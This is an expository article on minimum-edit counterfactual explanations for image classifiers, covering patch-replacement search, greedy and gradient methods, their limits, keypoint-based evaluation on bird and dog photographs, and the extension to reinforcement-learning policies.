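# Minimum-edit counterfactual explanations for image classifiers and their transfer to control policies

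## What does it mean to explain a decision by the smallest change that would reverse it?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model or process to give a specified other result. For example, if a lender's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which gave such explanations the mathematical form that most later work builds on. The explanation mentions only the model's input and output, so the applicant does not need to understand its internals, which in a modern neural network can run to millions of numbers. In 2019 researchers applied the idea to image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, by asking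 which few parts of the picture would have to change for the class to change. Others have tried to extend the idea to agents, programs that choose one action after another, as in playing a video game or driving a car.

Interest in such explanations is partly legal. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting judgment, handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, and it can be appropriate to tell such a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

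### Facts, foils and closest worlds

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) drew on more than 250 social-science publications and concluded that everyday explanations answer the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what did not (the foil). The foil determines what counts as a good answer. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. A foil also shortens the answer. If a program labels a picture as a spider and a user asks why it did not choose beetle, the answer can be that the animal has eight legs rather than six, without going through the eyes, wings and sting.

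In a counterfactual explanation, the foil is the other output, and the answer describes an input that would have produced it. Many inputs could do this. For example, a rejected applicant could have been a millionaire, or a different person altogether. Restricting the answer to the smallest change has a precedent in philosophy. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* describes the received view, on which "if p had been the case, q would have been" is true when q holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which p holds. Philosophers disagree about which similarities between worlds should weigh most, and the same disagreement arises in machine learning over the choice of a distance function.

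### The optimisation, with a loan

Write x for the original input, f for the model, y′ for the output the person asks about and d for a measure of distance between inputs. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, state the problem like this:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

A made-up lender's model adds an applicant's income to three times their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves any score of 60 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores 45, so they would need either 15 more income or 5 more savings to be approved. In plain pounds, the savings edit is smaller. But £5,000 may be a large difference in savings and an ordinary one in income, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance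 of people's values from the feature's median. If that figure is 10 for income and 2 for savings, the income edit has a size of 15/10 = 1.5 and the savings edit has a size of 5/2 = 2.5, so the smallest change is to raise income to 45. If we instead use straight-line distance in plain pounds, the smallest change is 1.5 more income together with 4.5 more savings, a distance of about 4.7.

Nobody can solve a neural network by hand in this way, so Wachter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimise

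λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raise the weight λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. In the loan example, with the weighted distance and a target score of 60, λ = 0.01 gives an income of 40 and a score of 55, still a refusal, because at that weight the last few points add more in distance than they remove in penalty. With λ = 0.1 the answer is 44.5, with λ = 1 it is 44.95, and it closes in on 45. The procedure is training turned around: training adjusts a network's weights to fit fixed data, and here the weights stay fixed while the input moves. The search can get stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours, so the researchers start it from several random places and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

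A test on law-school data shows how much the choice of distance matters. A small network was trained to predict first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The test then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would move the prediction to the average. For one strong student, with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the unweighted squared distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. The weighted distance left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 32.4. For the two Black students among the five shown, the explanation also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the network ignores it, because the explanations for the white students left race unchanged even though they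 described the same network.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Three of the five properties that recur in the literature are validity, proximity and sparsity. Validity means that the altered input gets the target output, proximity that it lies close to the original under the chosen distance, and sparsity that it differs from the original in few features. People find a short list of changes easier to take in, but sparsity can conflict with proximity. In the loan example, the straight-line answer covers less distance than either single edit but changes both features.

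Plausibility is harder to define. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) found that researchers use the word for at least three things: closeness to the original, falling within the range of realistic data, and resemblance to a typical member of the target class. From here on, it has its usual meaning, that the altered input could pass for a real example. Plausibility in this sense can also conflict with proximity. Verma and colleagues illustrate a case in which the shortest path across the model's decision boundary ends in a region with no training data, while a somewhat longer path stays close to the data.

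An explanation is actionable if the person who receives it could bring about the change it describes. Telling a loan applicant to become ten years younger is useless, and telling them to earn a degree doesn't account for the fact that they will be older when they finish. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) adds that actions read directly from a counterfactual may require more effort than necessary or fail to produce the result. Even good advice may fail if the lender replaces the model before the applicant returns. Actionability has no obvious meaning for a photograph of a bird, since nobody is expected to change the bird's features.

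There is little agreement on how to measure the quality of counterfactual explanations. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats validity, similarity and sparsity as fundamental and lists plausibility and actionability among seven further properties, but notes that formal definitions vary widely. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (August 2026) still found no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking their validity.

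Some combinations of properties are also impossible. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove several such results and illustrate their framework with a toy classifier that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the activity changes to skiing, it picks the mountain, but if the activity changes to climbing, it still picks the cinema. Changing the temperature, or both features, also alters the result for some new values and not others. So naming only the features to change, without their new values, cannot guarantee a different result for this input. A method that gives only this kind of explanation, and must guarantee a different result, will sometimes have to return nothing. Nearly all existing methods avoid the problem by giving the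 new values.

### Why marking the important regions is not enough

The most familiar way to explain an image classifier is with a saliency map, an image laid over the input that shows only which regions most influenced the output. Some methods compute the map from gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Others blur or remove parts of the image and record how much the output changes.

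Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, describe a bird that a network classifies as a Crested Auklet. A saliency map might highlight the crown, slender neck and coloured beak, but many of these regions look much the same on a Red Faced Cormorant, so the map does little to explain why the network did not choose that class. The counterfactual explanation marks the beak in the auklet photograph and the beak in a cormorant photograph, to show that the network would have been more likely to classify the bird as a cormorant if it had a beak like the cormorant's. The researchers find such pairs by replacing patches of one image's internal representation with patches of another's until the predicted class changes.

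Saliency maps have another weakness. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, cite a finding that some saliency techniques produce the same map even after the network's parameters are randomised. Such a map can hardly be describing what the network learned. This counts against only those techniques, and a saliency map is still a reasonable way to show where the evidence for a decision came from, though that is a different question from what change would reverse it.

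### Inside an image classifier

Unlike a loan application, which has a few named features, a photograph has a great many pixels, and no single pixel means anything. An explanation therefore needs a unit larger than a pixel, and the networks that classify images provide one.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter outputs a high number wherever the local pattern matches it, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grid of numbers. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger structures such as a wing or an eye. After several layers, the result is a feature map, a grid of h × w cells, each holding a vector of d numbers that describes one region of the image. The remaining layers, called the decision layers, use the whole map to compute a probability for every class, and the most probable class is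 the prediction.

Goyal and colleagues split the network into f, which computes the feature map, and g, which makes the decision from that map. For an image I, the output is g(f(I)), a list of log-probabilities. Here f is only the first half of the model, unlike the f in the loan formula. With this split, one can overwrite the vector in a single cell of the map, run g on the altered map and see whether the class has changed, without generating a new image.

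### From classes to actions

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, usually on a task described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state, and numerical rewards that score what happens. In the arcade game Space Invaders, a state can be the current screen image, an action can be "move left and shoot", and the reward can be the points gained. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

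One run of the agent leaves a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less. From time t the return is

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 0 and 10 give a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return.

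At a single frame, a game-playing policy closely resembles an image classifier. Olson and colleagues divide a trained game-playing network in two, much as Goyal and colleagues divide theirs. The early layers turn the screen into a vector, and the last part turns that vector into a probability for each action. Actions take the place of classes, so the formula from the loan example still applies. The counterfactual is the state s′ nearest to s for which π(s′) = a′, where a′ is the action the user expected. In one of their examples, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would have moved right if one enemy had been absent from the screen. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) accept the likeness at this level in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They note that in both settings an opaque model takes in many features and gives a single output, and that researchers have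 applied saliency maps to agents with little alteration.

Minimum-edit counterfactuals probably explain less about a control policy than about an image classifier. A classifier's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, whereas an agent's action helps determine the next state, and the current state arose partly from the agent's earlier actions. The reason for an action may therefore lie several steps back, or in a goal several steps ahead, where no edit to the current frame would reveal it.

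## How is the smallest edit to an image defined and found?

Goyal and colleagues explain why a network assigns a query image I to class c by using a distractor image I′, which the network assigns to a different class, c′. An explanation is a list of patches in the query, each paired with a patch in the distractor, such that copying the distractor's patches over the query's changes the prediction from c to c′. The minimum-edit counterfactual problem is to find the shortest such list.

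### Why patches rather than pixels

The penalty method from the loan example would also run on raw pixels. But a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and Goyal and colleagues thought a search with that much freedom was unlikely to produce anything a person could interpret. In an earlier experiment that supports this view, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015, *Inceptionism*) adjusted random noise towards an image that a network would label a banana. This worked badly until they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated. Pixel changes can also flip a classifier's label while being too faint for a person to see.

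With a distractor image, every replacement comes from a real photograph, so the researcher needs no image generator and can present the result by outlining regions in the two pictures. The distractor also guarantees a solution, because copying all of its cells into the same positions in the query turns the query's feature map into the distractor's, which the network already assigns to c′. However, this approach requires pictures of the other class, and Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, object that this is not feasible in every setting. Their own method removes segments of the query image until the class changes. It needs no second picture, but it has to fill the gaps with something.

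Using patches from real images does not guarantee that the edited whole is realistic. The edit takes place in the feature map, where it mixes vectors from two photographs, and there may be no image that the network would map to that mixture. Goyal and colleagues write the edited map as f(I*), but the search never has to produce an image I*.

### The problem in symbols

Here f again computes the feature map, and g turns the map into a log-probability for each class. One can write an h × w map as a table with hw rows, one per cell, and d columns, one per number in a cell's vector. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, produces a 7 × 7 map with 512 numbers per cell, so its table has 49 rows and 512 columns.

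Two more objects specify an edit. The vector a has one entry for each query cell, which is 1 for a cell to replace and 0 for a cell to keep. The permutation matrix P determines which distractor cell goes where. It is an hw × hw table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column, and multiplying f(I′) by it puts the distractor's rows in a new order. The edited map is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

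where 1 is a vector of ones and ∘ multiplies each row of a table by the matching entry of a vector. Where a is 0, the query's row stays. Where a is 1, a row from the distractor takes its place.

For example, suppose a map has four cells, with vectors x₁ to x₄ in the query and y₁ to y₄ in the distractor. Replacing the query's second cell with the distractor's third requires a = (0, 1, 0, 0) and a P whose second row has its 1 in the third column. The second row of P f(I′) is then y₃, and the edited map is x₁, y₃, x₃, x₄. The other rows of P have no effect because a is 0 there.

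The minimum-edit counterfactual problem is then:

minimise ‖a‖₁ over a and P, subject to c′ = argmax g((1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′))

with every entry of a equal to 0 or 1 and P a permutation matrix. The quantity ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the entries of a, which is the number of replaced cells, and argmax picks the class with the highest log-probability. The explanation consists of the pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ = 1 and Pᵢⱼ = 1.

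This has the same form as the loan problem, with the number of replaced cells as the distance. Swapping one patch of sky for an almost identical patch therefore adds as much distance as swapping a beak for a very different beak. The distance also doesn't depend on position, so a cell from the bottom left of the distractor can replace one at the top right of the query, even if they show different parts of the bird.

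### How many edits there are to try

On a 7 × 7 map, a single edit means choosing one of 49 query cells and one of 49 distractor cells, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 candidates. For two edits, there are 1,176 ways to choose two query cells and 49 × 48 = 2,352 ways to fill them, since a permutation uses each distractor cell only once. That makes 2,765,952 candidates. With n cells and k edits, the number is

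C(n, k) × n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells from n. For five edits it comes to about 4.4 × 10¹⁴. Goyal and colleagues give the growth as (hw)^(2+k), which is right for two edits but too slow for more. The exact count grows roughly as (hw)^(2k), and on a 7 × 7 map each further edit, up to the fifth, multiplies the number of candidates by at least 400.

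Exhaustive search becomes impractical even in simpler settings. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, looked for the fewest films to delete from a person's viewing history so that a model would stop predicting that the viewer was male. For a viewer with 34 films, trying every combination in order of size took 117 minutes to find the answer, which was six deletions. For a viewer with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round, which had more than 20 million combinations. The number of combinations grows much faster for images, because each cell in a 7 × 7 feature map has 49 possible replacements, while a film can only be deleted.

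### Greedy search

Goyal and colleagues build the edit one replacement at a time, each time choosing the replacement that helps most, so the edit is not guaranteed to be the smallest. The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute f(I) and f(I′), and make a working copy of the query's map.
2. Overwrite one cell of the working copy with one cell of the distractor, run g, note the log-probability of c′, and undo the change.
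3. Do the same for every other pair of a query cell and a distractor cell.
4. Make the replacement with the highest log-probability permanent, and record the pair.
5. If g now predicts c′, stop and return the recorded pairs. Otherwise go back to step 2, leaving out the cells already replaced.

The expensive part is g. The feature extractor runs only twice, once for each photograph, while g runs up to h²w² times in every round. For m rounds the total cost is

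2·C_f + m·h²w²·C_g

where C_f and C_g are the costs of running f and g once. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, put numbers on this for VGG-16. One run of f takes about 15.4 billion multiply-add operations and one run of g about 0.12 billion. The first round therefore takes about 319 billion operations, and 90% of them go into running g on the 2,401 altered maps. Five rounds need at most 12,005 runs of g, compared with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ for trying every set of five edits.

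The amount of computation depends on the square of the number of cells, so it helps to split the network late, where the map is small. A 14 × 14 map would have 38,416 pairs to try in the first round, sixteen times as many as a 7 × 7 map, and g would contain more layers.

Later researchers have kept the greedy search and shortened the list of pairs. Vandenhende and colleagues use a second network to measure how alike two cells are, which takes little computation per pair, and then run g only on the most similar 10%. This reduces the computation for a single edit from 327 billion operations, including the second network, to 67 billion. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) outline the animal in each photograph with a segmentation program and skip every pair that includes background. If the bird fills 20 of the 49 cells in each picture,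 400 pairs remain. They then prioritize the query cells that contributed most to the original prediction.

### Using gradients instead of trying every pair

Instead of trying every pair, Goyal and colleagues' second method uses the gradients of g to find the best single edit. Because g is differentiable, these gradients can be calculated, and they show how its output responds to a small change anywhere in the map. But a and P contain only zeros and ones, so their entries can't change by small amounts. The method therefore allows fractions, as long as the entries of a, and those in each row of P, are non-negative and add up to 1.

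To keep these conditions satisfied automatically, they compute a from an unconstrained vector α with the softmax function,

aᵢ = e^(αᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(αⱼ)

and compute each row of P in the same way from a row of an unconstrained matrix M. Gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.3, then adjusts α and M to raise the log-probability of c′. For a 7 × 7 map that is 49 + 2,401 = 2,450 numbers.

Fractional entries no longer describe a replacement. If a cell's entry in a is 0.3, the edited cell keeps 70% of the query's vector and gets 30% of a blend of distractor vectors, which nobody can point to in a photograph. Goyal and colleagues therefore penalise the entropy of a and of each row of P, which pushes the weights towards a single query cell and a single distractor cell. Entropy measures how evenly a set of weights is spread. For example, α = (2, 0, 0) gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, with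 an entropy of 0.67. With α = (5, 0, 0), the first weight is about 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.08.

This method needs fewer runs of g on average, but it can select a pair that isn't the best. It replaces only the search for the best single edit and still adds edits one at a time, so any error from choosing them greedily remains.

### When greedy search misses the minimum

In an invented example with only two classes, c and c′, the margin is the log-probability of c′ minus the log-probability of c. The prediction flips to c′ when the margin rises above zero. The margin starts at −4, and there are three candidate replacements. Replacement A raises it by 2. Replacements B and C each raise it by 1 on their own, but by 5 together.

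| Edits made | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | −4 |
| A | −2 |
| B alone, or C alone | −3 |
| A and B, or A and C | −1 |
| B and C | +1 |
| A, B and C | +3 |

Greedy search begins with A, because A brings the margin to −2, the best any single edit can reach. It then adds B or C, which brings the margin to −1, and needs the other to get past zero. It returns three edits, although B and C alone would have been enough.

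An ordinary network can easily behave like this. B might be a hooked beak and C a patch of red skin around the eye, with one unit in g that responds only when both are present. Writing A, B and C as 1 if the edit is made and 0 if not, the margin is

−4 + 2A + B + C + 3·max(0, B + C − 1)

and the last term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common building blocks of neural networks.

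With two classes, the search can miss the minimum only when its answer has three or more edits. The first round tries every possible single replacement, so if the best one doesn't flip the prediction, none does, and a two-edit answer must be a minimum. Answers are typically longer than three edits. When Vandenhende and colleagues ran Goyal and colleagues' method on bird photographs, it needed 5.5 edits on average with VGG-16 and 3.6 with ResNet-50, another standard classifier.

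Vermeire and Martens also search over image segments greedily, and they recognise that with a nonlinear model the result may include unnecessary segments. As a partial remedy, they suggest testing every subset of the result and keeping the smallest one that still changes the class. In the example, A, B and C have six smaller non-empty subsets, and testing them finds the pair B and C. This takes little computation, since even five edits have only 30 such subsets.

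But the check can only remove edits that greedy search has already made. Add two more edits to the example, D and E, which raise the margin by 1.5 and 1.2 regardless of the other edits. Greedy search now picks A, D and E and stops at a margin of +0.7. Removing any one of the three would make the margin negative, so the check removes nothing and the two-edit answer is not found. The result is irreducible, meaning that no smaller subset of its edits would be enough, but it is not a minimum.

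There is some evidence that greedy search makes more edits than necessary with real classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues added their shortened list of pairs to Goyal and colleagues' method, the average number of edits fell from 3.5 to 3.0 for ResNet-50 on birds, and it also fell for VGG-16 and on photographs of dogs. The full search could have made every replacement on the shorter list. So if both versions ran on the same pairs of photographs, the true minimum averages 3.0 or less, and the full greedy search averaged at least half an edit more than that minimum. The gap could be larger, since the shortened search is also greedy. Vandenhende and colleagues left searching for several replacements at once to future work, and Zhang and colleagues still replace one cell at a time.

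### When greedy search is exact

The example depends on B and C being worth more together than apart. That cannot happen if g only averages the vectors of all the cells and applies a linear layer. Each class score is then a weighted sum of the averaged numbers plus a constant, so each cell makes a separate contribution to it. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used these contributions in networks of this kind to map which regions of an image count towards a class.

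The same is true of the margin. Let w_c and w_c′ be the linear layer's weights for the two classes, v their difference w_c′ − w_c, and b the difference between the two constants. For a map with cell vectors z₁ to zₙ, the margin is

b + (v·z₁ + v·z₂ + … + v·zₙ) / n

Replacing the query vector xᵢ with the distractor vector yⱼ changes the score by (v·yⱼ − v·xᵢ)/n, regardless of any other edits. The largest gain from k edits therefore comes from replacing the k query cells whose v·x is lowest with the k distractor cells whose v·y is highest. Greedy search does this one pair at a time. If it hasn't flipped the prediction after k edits, no set of k edits could, so its answer is always a minimum.

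For instance, suppose b is 0 and the map has four cells, with values of −6, −5, −1 and 0 in the query and 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the distractor. The margin starts at −12/4 = −3. Replacing the −6 with the 4 raises the margin by 2.5, to −0.5, and no other single edit raises it as much. Replacing the −5 with the 3 then raises it by 2, to 1.5, so the minimum is two edits.

The proof covers only two classes. With three, c′ must overtake both of the others, and greedy search can miss the smallest edit even when gains are additive. Suppose c′ trails the current class by 4 and the third class by 3. Edit A gains 2 on both, B gains 5 on the current class only, and C gains 4 on the third class only. B and C together put c′ ahead of each class by 1. But A alone raises the log-probability of c′ more than B or C alone, so greedy search picks A first and then still needs both B and C, using three edits instead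 of two.

For networks with hidden layers, it is unlikely that any fast method always finds the smallest edit. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the closely related problem of changing a model's output by flipping as few binary inputs as possible. For a linear model, flipping the inputs that contribute most to the current output solves the problem. For ReLU networks, they proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

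Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, and the same idea works for patches. The problem is to choose the fewest corners on a street map so that every street has a chosen corner on at least one end. Each corner is assigned a cell, and every query cell holds a 0 and every distractor cell a 1. For each street, g has a unit that computes max(0, 1 − p − q), where p and q are the values in the cells at its two ends. The unit outputs 1 if neither cell has been replaced and 0 otherwise. If the margin is ½ minus the sum of these units, the prediction flips exactly when the replaced cells cover every street. A method that always found the smallest edit would therefore also solve vertex cover. This result concerns the worst case as maps get larger, so a trained classifier with 49 cells could be much easier.

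### What the minimum depends on

Even an exact minimum would depend on where the network is split. In ResNet-50, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so splitting there gives the additive g described above and makes the search easiest to trust. Vandenhende and colleagues got better results by splitting a little earlier. In their version of the method, this reduced the average number of edits on bird photographs from 8.0 to 3.2.

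They attribute the difference to the receptive field, the area of the photograph that can influence a cell. In a 7 × 7 map of an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels across, but they report a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 299 for ResNet-50. The vector in a cell can therefore carry information from almost anywhere in the picture. When an explanation outlines a beak, the search may also have copied traces of the head, the body and the background.

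The minimum also depends on the distractor, because its pose may hide the part that distinguishes the two classes. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore allow replacement cells from several photographs of the other class. Adding photographs cannot raise the true minimum, because every earlier edit remains possible. In their test with VGG-16 on birds, the average number of edits fell from 5.5 to 3.5, but computing time rose from 0.81 to 9.98 seconds.

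## Do the edits pick out meaningful parts, and do they help people learn?

Goyal and colleagues ran their greedy search on four collections of images, and the correct edit is known for the simplest one. Each of its pictures is a 3 × 3 grid with a circle, a square or a triangle in one cell. To turn a circle into a square, the search should replace the cell that holds the circle with the cell that holds the square, and it did so every time. With photographs of birds, nobody knows in advance which parts the network relies on, so researchers have counted the edits, checked whether they fall on recognisable parts of the bird, and tested whether people learn from them.

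### How many edits it takes to change the class

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing the network's prediction required replacing an average of 2.67 of the 16 cells in its feature map. On Sanskrit characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from 50 writing systems, the average was 1.46. The second average may be lower because that network was less accurate, and uncertain predictions take fewer replacements to change. It identified 66.8% of the test characters correctly, while the MNIST network identified 98.4% of the digits.

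Most of the later evidence comes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. With VGG-16 and its 49 cells, the search needed 7.4 edits on average when Goyal and colleagues picked the other species at random, and 5.3 when they picked the species with the most similar features. Vandenhende and colleagues closely reproduced the second result with their own copy of the network, getting 5.4. The gradient method chose the same best edit as the full search in 80% of cases. On average, its edit gave the target class 92% as much probability as the best edit did.

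Goyal and colleagues also tested how much an explanation depends on the distractor. When they swapped one photograph of the target species for another, the first edit fell on the same cell of the query image 78% of the time. When they changed the target species, the first edit stayed on the same cell 42% of the time, still far more than the 2% expected for two cells picked at random from 49. One likely reason is that the probabilities of all the classes add up to one, so overwriting the strongest evidence for the current species makes every other species more probable, whichever one the user asked about. The first edit may therefore partly explain why the classifier chose P, rather than why it chose P over Q.

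### Where the edits fall

In both photographs, 97% of the chosen cells lay on the bird rather than the background. Some of the explanations are easy to read. For example, the network misclassified a Red-winged Blackbird as a Bronzed Cowbird in a photograph where the red wing spot was hardly visible. To correct the label, the search copied in a red spot from another blackbird. Another explanation, however, replaced a bird's head with the long legs of a different bird.

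CUB makes it possible to count such mismatches, because each photograph comes with up to 15 labelled points, called keypoints, that mark parts such as the beak, crown and tail. Two measures use them. In 2023, Böttger, Cech and colleagues, in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations Using Semantic Part Locations*, wrote them out formally. For an edit that replaces query cell i with distractor cell j:

Near-KP = ½ · [cell i contains a keypoint] + ½ · [cell j contains a keypoint]

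Same-KP = 1 if both cells contain a keypoint of the same part, and 0 otherwise

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing a head with legs scores 1 on Near-KP and 0 on Same-KP. Replacing a patch of sky with a beak scores ½ on Near-KP and 0 on Same-KP. Researchers report the averages as percentages.

Goyal and colleagues reported that 75% of the edited query cells and 80% of the distractor cells were near a keypoint, but only 20% of the edits matched the same part in both birds. When Vandenhende and colleagues repeated the evaluation, they got lower figures, 55% for cells near a keypoint (Near-KP) and 8.6% for edits that matched the same part (Same-KP), possibly because the two groups counted nearness differently.

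That somewhat overstates the problem, because a keypoint marks roughly the centre of a part. If a wing covers two cells, only one of them counts as the wing, so even a sensible set of edits would score below 100%.

### Adding a term for matching parts

Vandenhende and colleagues changed the rule for choosing the next edit, so that it rewards similar-looking parts as well as progress towards the target class. The reward comes from the second network that they also use to shorten the list of pairs. It computes a vector for every cell, uᵢ for query cell i and u′ⱼ for distractor cell j, and the dot product uᵢ·u′ⱼ is large when the two regions look alike. For each query cell, a softmax turns these products into weights:

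sᵢⱼ = e^(uᵢ·u′ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(uᵢ·u′ₖ/τ)

The sum runs over all the distractor cells. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how much more weight the formula gives to closer matches. If two distractor cells have dot products of 0.8 and 0.6 with a query cell, the first gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the second. With τ = 1, it would get only 1.2 times the weight.

The search then picks the pair of cells with the highest value of

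log p(c′) + λ log sᵢⱼ

where p(c′) is the probability of the target class after the edit and λ is 0.4. For example, suppose that replacing a wing with a head would raise p(c′) to 0.30, but that the match has a weight of only 0.01. The total is −1.20 − 1.84 = −3.05. Replacing the wing with another wing raises p(c′) only to 0.20, but with a matching weight of 0.30 the total is −1.61 − 0.48 = −2.09, so the search chooses the wing.

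The second network must recognise a beak whatever its shape. The bird classifier is a poor choice because its training taught it to distinguish hooked beaks from straight ones. Vandenhende and colleagues instead used a self-supervised network, which learns from photographs without labels. With one distractor image, Same-KP was 10.1% using the classifier's own vectors and 22.0% using the self-supervised network. A detector trained on the keypoints themselves reached only 22.2%, so better part recognition would probably add little.

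The table shows how the matching term affected VGG-16's results on birds, alone and combined with the extra distractor images and the shortened list of pairs.

| Search | Near-KP | Same-KP | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' search | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With the matching term | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractor images | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
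| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, and only the most similar pairs | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The full method raises same-part matches from 8.3% to 35.3% and lowers the number of edits from 5.5 to 3.9. The whole reduction in edits comes from using several distractor images. The matching term increases the number of edits, from 5.5 to 6.8 on its own and from 3.5 to 3.8 with several distractor images. The extra images also make matching easier, since at least one is more likely to show the right part in a similar pose.

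On photographs of dogs, the matching term added more edits than the extra photographs removed. With VGG-16, Same-KP rose from 3.7% to 16.4%, but edits also rose from 6.3 to 6.6. With ResNet-50, edits rose from 4.3 to 4.8. A stricter version of the rule does worse still. Vandenhende and colleagues sorted cells into 50 groups of similar appearance and allowed replacements only within a group. On birds, with a single distractor image, this search needed 9.3 edits, and Same-KP was only 13.3%.

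Böttger and colleagues found the same conflict when they tried many settings of a related search. Settings that produced more same-part matches on the first edit tended to need more edits in total, with a rank correlation of 0.60. The correlation was weaker, at 0.26, when matches were counted over all edits. An explanation people can follow is therefore often not the smallest one, and a search with a matching term no longer solves the minimum-edit problem as Goyal and colleagues posed it.

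### Other ways to choose the regions

*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) replaces the search with three heatmaps of the query image. They show which regions support the predicted class, which support the alternative, and where the network is confident. The method inverts the second map and multiplies all three, which leaves the regions that clearly support the predicted class but not the alternative. Repeating this for the distractor image with the classes reversed gives a matching region. With ResNet-50, the method processed about 79 images a second, compared with 1.1 for Goyal and colleagues' search. However, SCOUT does not test whether swapping the two regions would change the prediction, so it doesn't produce a minimum edit.

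In Vandenhende and colleagues' tests on bird images with VGG-16, SCOUT matched parts about as often as the first edit of Goyal and colleagues' search (18.1% and 17.2%). With ResNet-50, SCOUT matched parts much less often than that first edit (4.4% and 11.5%). The first edit of Vandenhende and colleagues' own method matched parts more often than either, at 39.6% with VGG-16 and 36.1% with ResNet-50.

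Böttger and colleagues object that fully understanding Vandenhende and colleagues' explanations also requires understanding the second network, which is as opaque as the first. They added a term that rewards an edit when the dataset's labels put the same part in both cells. This raised Same-KP by at least 17 percentage points and cut the average number of edits by 0.1. In its simplest form, though, the new term equals 1 in exactly the cases where Same-KP does. The search was optimising the score the researchers used to judge it, so the higher score is weak evidence of better explanations.

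WSAE-Net, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025, combines their background filter with a similarity test. It keeps only the query cells that contributed most to the prediction, up to half of the total weight. Each cell of the next table gives the figure for Vandenhende and colleagues' method first, then the figure for WSAE-Net.

| Images and network | Same-KP, first edit | Same-KP, all edits | Edits |
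|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 36.1%, 29.4% | 30.2%, 29.1% | 3.2, 3.0 |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 39.6%, 38.4% | 35.3%, 36.5% | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 22.6%, 23.2% | 16.7%, 18.2% | 4.8, 4.2 |
| Dogs, VGG-16 | 23.5%, 22.9% | 16.4%, 17.5% | 6.6, 5.9 |

WSAE-Net needs fewer edits in all four comparisons, and substantially fewer on dogs. Its first edit matches parts less often in three of the four, and for ResNet-50 on birds it also matches parts less often over all edits. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the most important region for one species often being a different part from the most important region for the other.

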